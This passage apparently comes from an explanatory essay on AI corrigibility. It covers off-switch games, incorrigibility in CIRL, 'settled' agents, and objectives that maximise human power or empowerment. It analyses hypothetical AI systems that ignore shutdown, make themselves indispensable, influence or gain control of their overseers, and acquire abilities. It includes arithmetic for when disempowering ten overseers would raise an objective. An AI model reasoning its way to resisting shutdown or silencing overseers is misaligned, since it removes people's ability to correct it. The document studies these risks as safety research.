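At a standard deviation of 0.25, almost any delay or inconvenience would be enough reason not to ask. A robot that has learned a lot about what people want may therefore have less reason to defer to them than it did at the start. This is harmless if the robot's confidence is justified, but people keep an off-switch partly to guard against unjustified confidence.

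People also make mistakes. Suppose the person deciding on the plan worth 10 or −10 is wrong with probability ε, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then better than carrying out the plan only if ε is below the probability that the plan is bad. If that probability is 40%, the robot should defer to anyone who is wrong less than 40% of the time, but if it is 1%, the robot should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time. Refusing to defer can be right, as when a small child presses a button to stop a driverless car on a motorway. But the robot uses its own estimates of both probabilities, so if it is overconfident, it will ignore people who are right.

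A faulty model can remove a system's reason to defer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) constructs cases in which errors in the reward functions that designers supply leave a system with no incentive to obey a shutdown command. For example, suppose a cleaning robot's candidate reward functions differ only in how much they value each room's tidiness, and none accounts for the cat's safety. The robot will be certain that vacuuming under the sofa is good, even when the cat is there. If the owner reaches for the switch to protect the cat, the robot can only interpret this as a mistake, so it has no reason to stop.

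The robot may also be able to learn what the person knows without giving up control, by asking for the person's opinion and keeping the final decision. By Good's theorem, this is at least as good for the robot as letting the person decide, since it can always choose to follow the advice. If the person sometimes makes mistakes that the robot can recognise, keeping the decision is strictly better. The off-switch game rules out this option because the robot can learn the person's judgement only through the switch. A robot with another source of information, such as secret observation, could have no reason left to accept being switched off.

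*The Veto Variable* contrasts uncertain agents with "settled" ones, which see no value in having their goals or methods corrected. For a settled agent, people's ability to override it only creates a risk of failure. Giving it a benevolent goal doesn't remove the problem. An agent that wants people to flourish has a reason not to kill them, but it can make an override less likely without harming anyone, for instance by making itself indispensable or influencing the people in charge. According to the paper, it is disputed how common such agents are.

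### Agents that aim at human power

Some researchers would make human power part of the AI's objective, whereas AUP limits changes in the agent's own abilities. Early work on this idea used empowerment. Turner and colleagues cite studies of games in which an agent that minimised a human player's empowerment became an opponent and agents that maximised it became helpful.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define power by a person's chances of achieving many possible goals. Let V_h(s, g) be how likely person h is to achieve goal g from state s, as a number between 0 and 1. The person's power is based on

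X_h(s) = Σ_g V_h(s, g)^ζ

where the exponent ζ is above 1, so reliable abilities count for more. With ζ = 2, being certain of achieving one of two goals scores 1, but having an even chance of each scores only 0.5. POWER would treat the two situations alike if achieving each goal were worth 1. The definition also differs from POWER in using a model of how people really behave, with their limited rationality and social norms, where POWER assumes an optimal policy.

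The AI then combines different people's scores in a way that penalises inequality. In a simple version, it tries to maximise −Σ_h 1/X_h, where X_h is person h's score. If two people each have a score of 4, the total is −0.5. Changing their scores to 2 and 7 would raise the sum of the scores from 8 to 9 but lower the AI's objective to −0.64. The AI maximises this objective "softly", by choosing better actions more often instead of always choosing the best. Heitzig and Potham worked out the consequences in several simple situations, and cautiously suggest that such an objective might be safer than giving an AI a utility function directly.

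Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea with programmers in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a language model to suggest code that is easy to predict from what the programmer has already written, and to stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them at a 31% higher rate. This is encouraging evidence that the method makes a better coding assistant, but the study didn't involve an assistant that could gain by taking control from the user.

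Helping one person can also reduce what others can do. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) placed an assistant in gridworlds with more than one person. When the assistant maximised one person's empowerment, it sometimes greatly reduced another person's influence and rewards. Maximising their joint empowerment reduced this problem, but the person the assistant was meant to help then received less reward.

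Any such objective also depends on which goals count. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example of the useless switches showed that an assistant that maximises empowerment may give people control over things they don't care about. A list of goals avoids that mistake only if it includes what people want. The list may also include goals that people shouldn't be able to achieve, such as hurting their neighbours. The objective would then favour helping people achieve those goals, unless the neighbours lost enough power to outweigh the gain.

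An AI whose goal is human power does not have to remain weak either. In the experiment with identical reward functions, the human did best when the AI was in a strong position. An AI that expects to use its abilities to help people would have a reason to acquire more abilities, and perhaps to avoid being switched off.

The people who can switch the agent off are also likely to be few. *The Veto Variable* shows why this matters when the agent's objective adds up the welfare of a whole population. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, a settled agent benefits from gaining control of its overseers if doing so brings it closer to its goal by a larger fraction than the overseers' share of the population. If it would gain 0.1% of its goal in a population of eight billion, at least eight million people would have to hold the override for taking control not to be worthwhile.

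The same problem can arise with human power, even when the objective penalises inequality. Suppose everyone can reliably achieve 100 goals, giving each person a score of 100, and one of those goals for each of ten overseers is stopping the AI. Taking that ability away lowers each overseer's score to 99, which reduces the AI's objective by a total of about 0.001 under the simple formula above. If the AI expects that, without interruptions, it could raise the scores of a million other people from 100 to 100.1, its objective rises by about 10. The inequality penalty has little effect because the overseers are still almost as powerful as everyone else.

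Designers could give much more weight to the ability to stop the AI, but they would then be relying on that weighting, not on the general aim of increasing human power. *The Veto Variable* describes the agent's own belief that oversight is worth keeping as the strongest protection. If the agent thinks the overseers may catch an error that affects everyone, the fact that there are only ten of them doesn't reduce the expected loss from silencing them.
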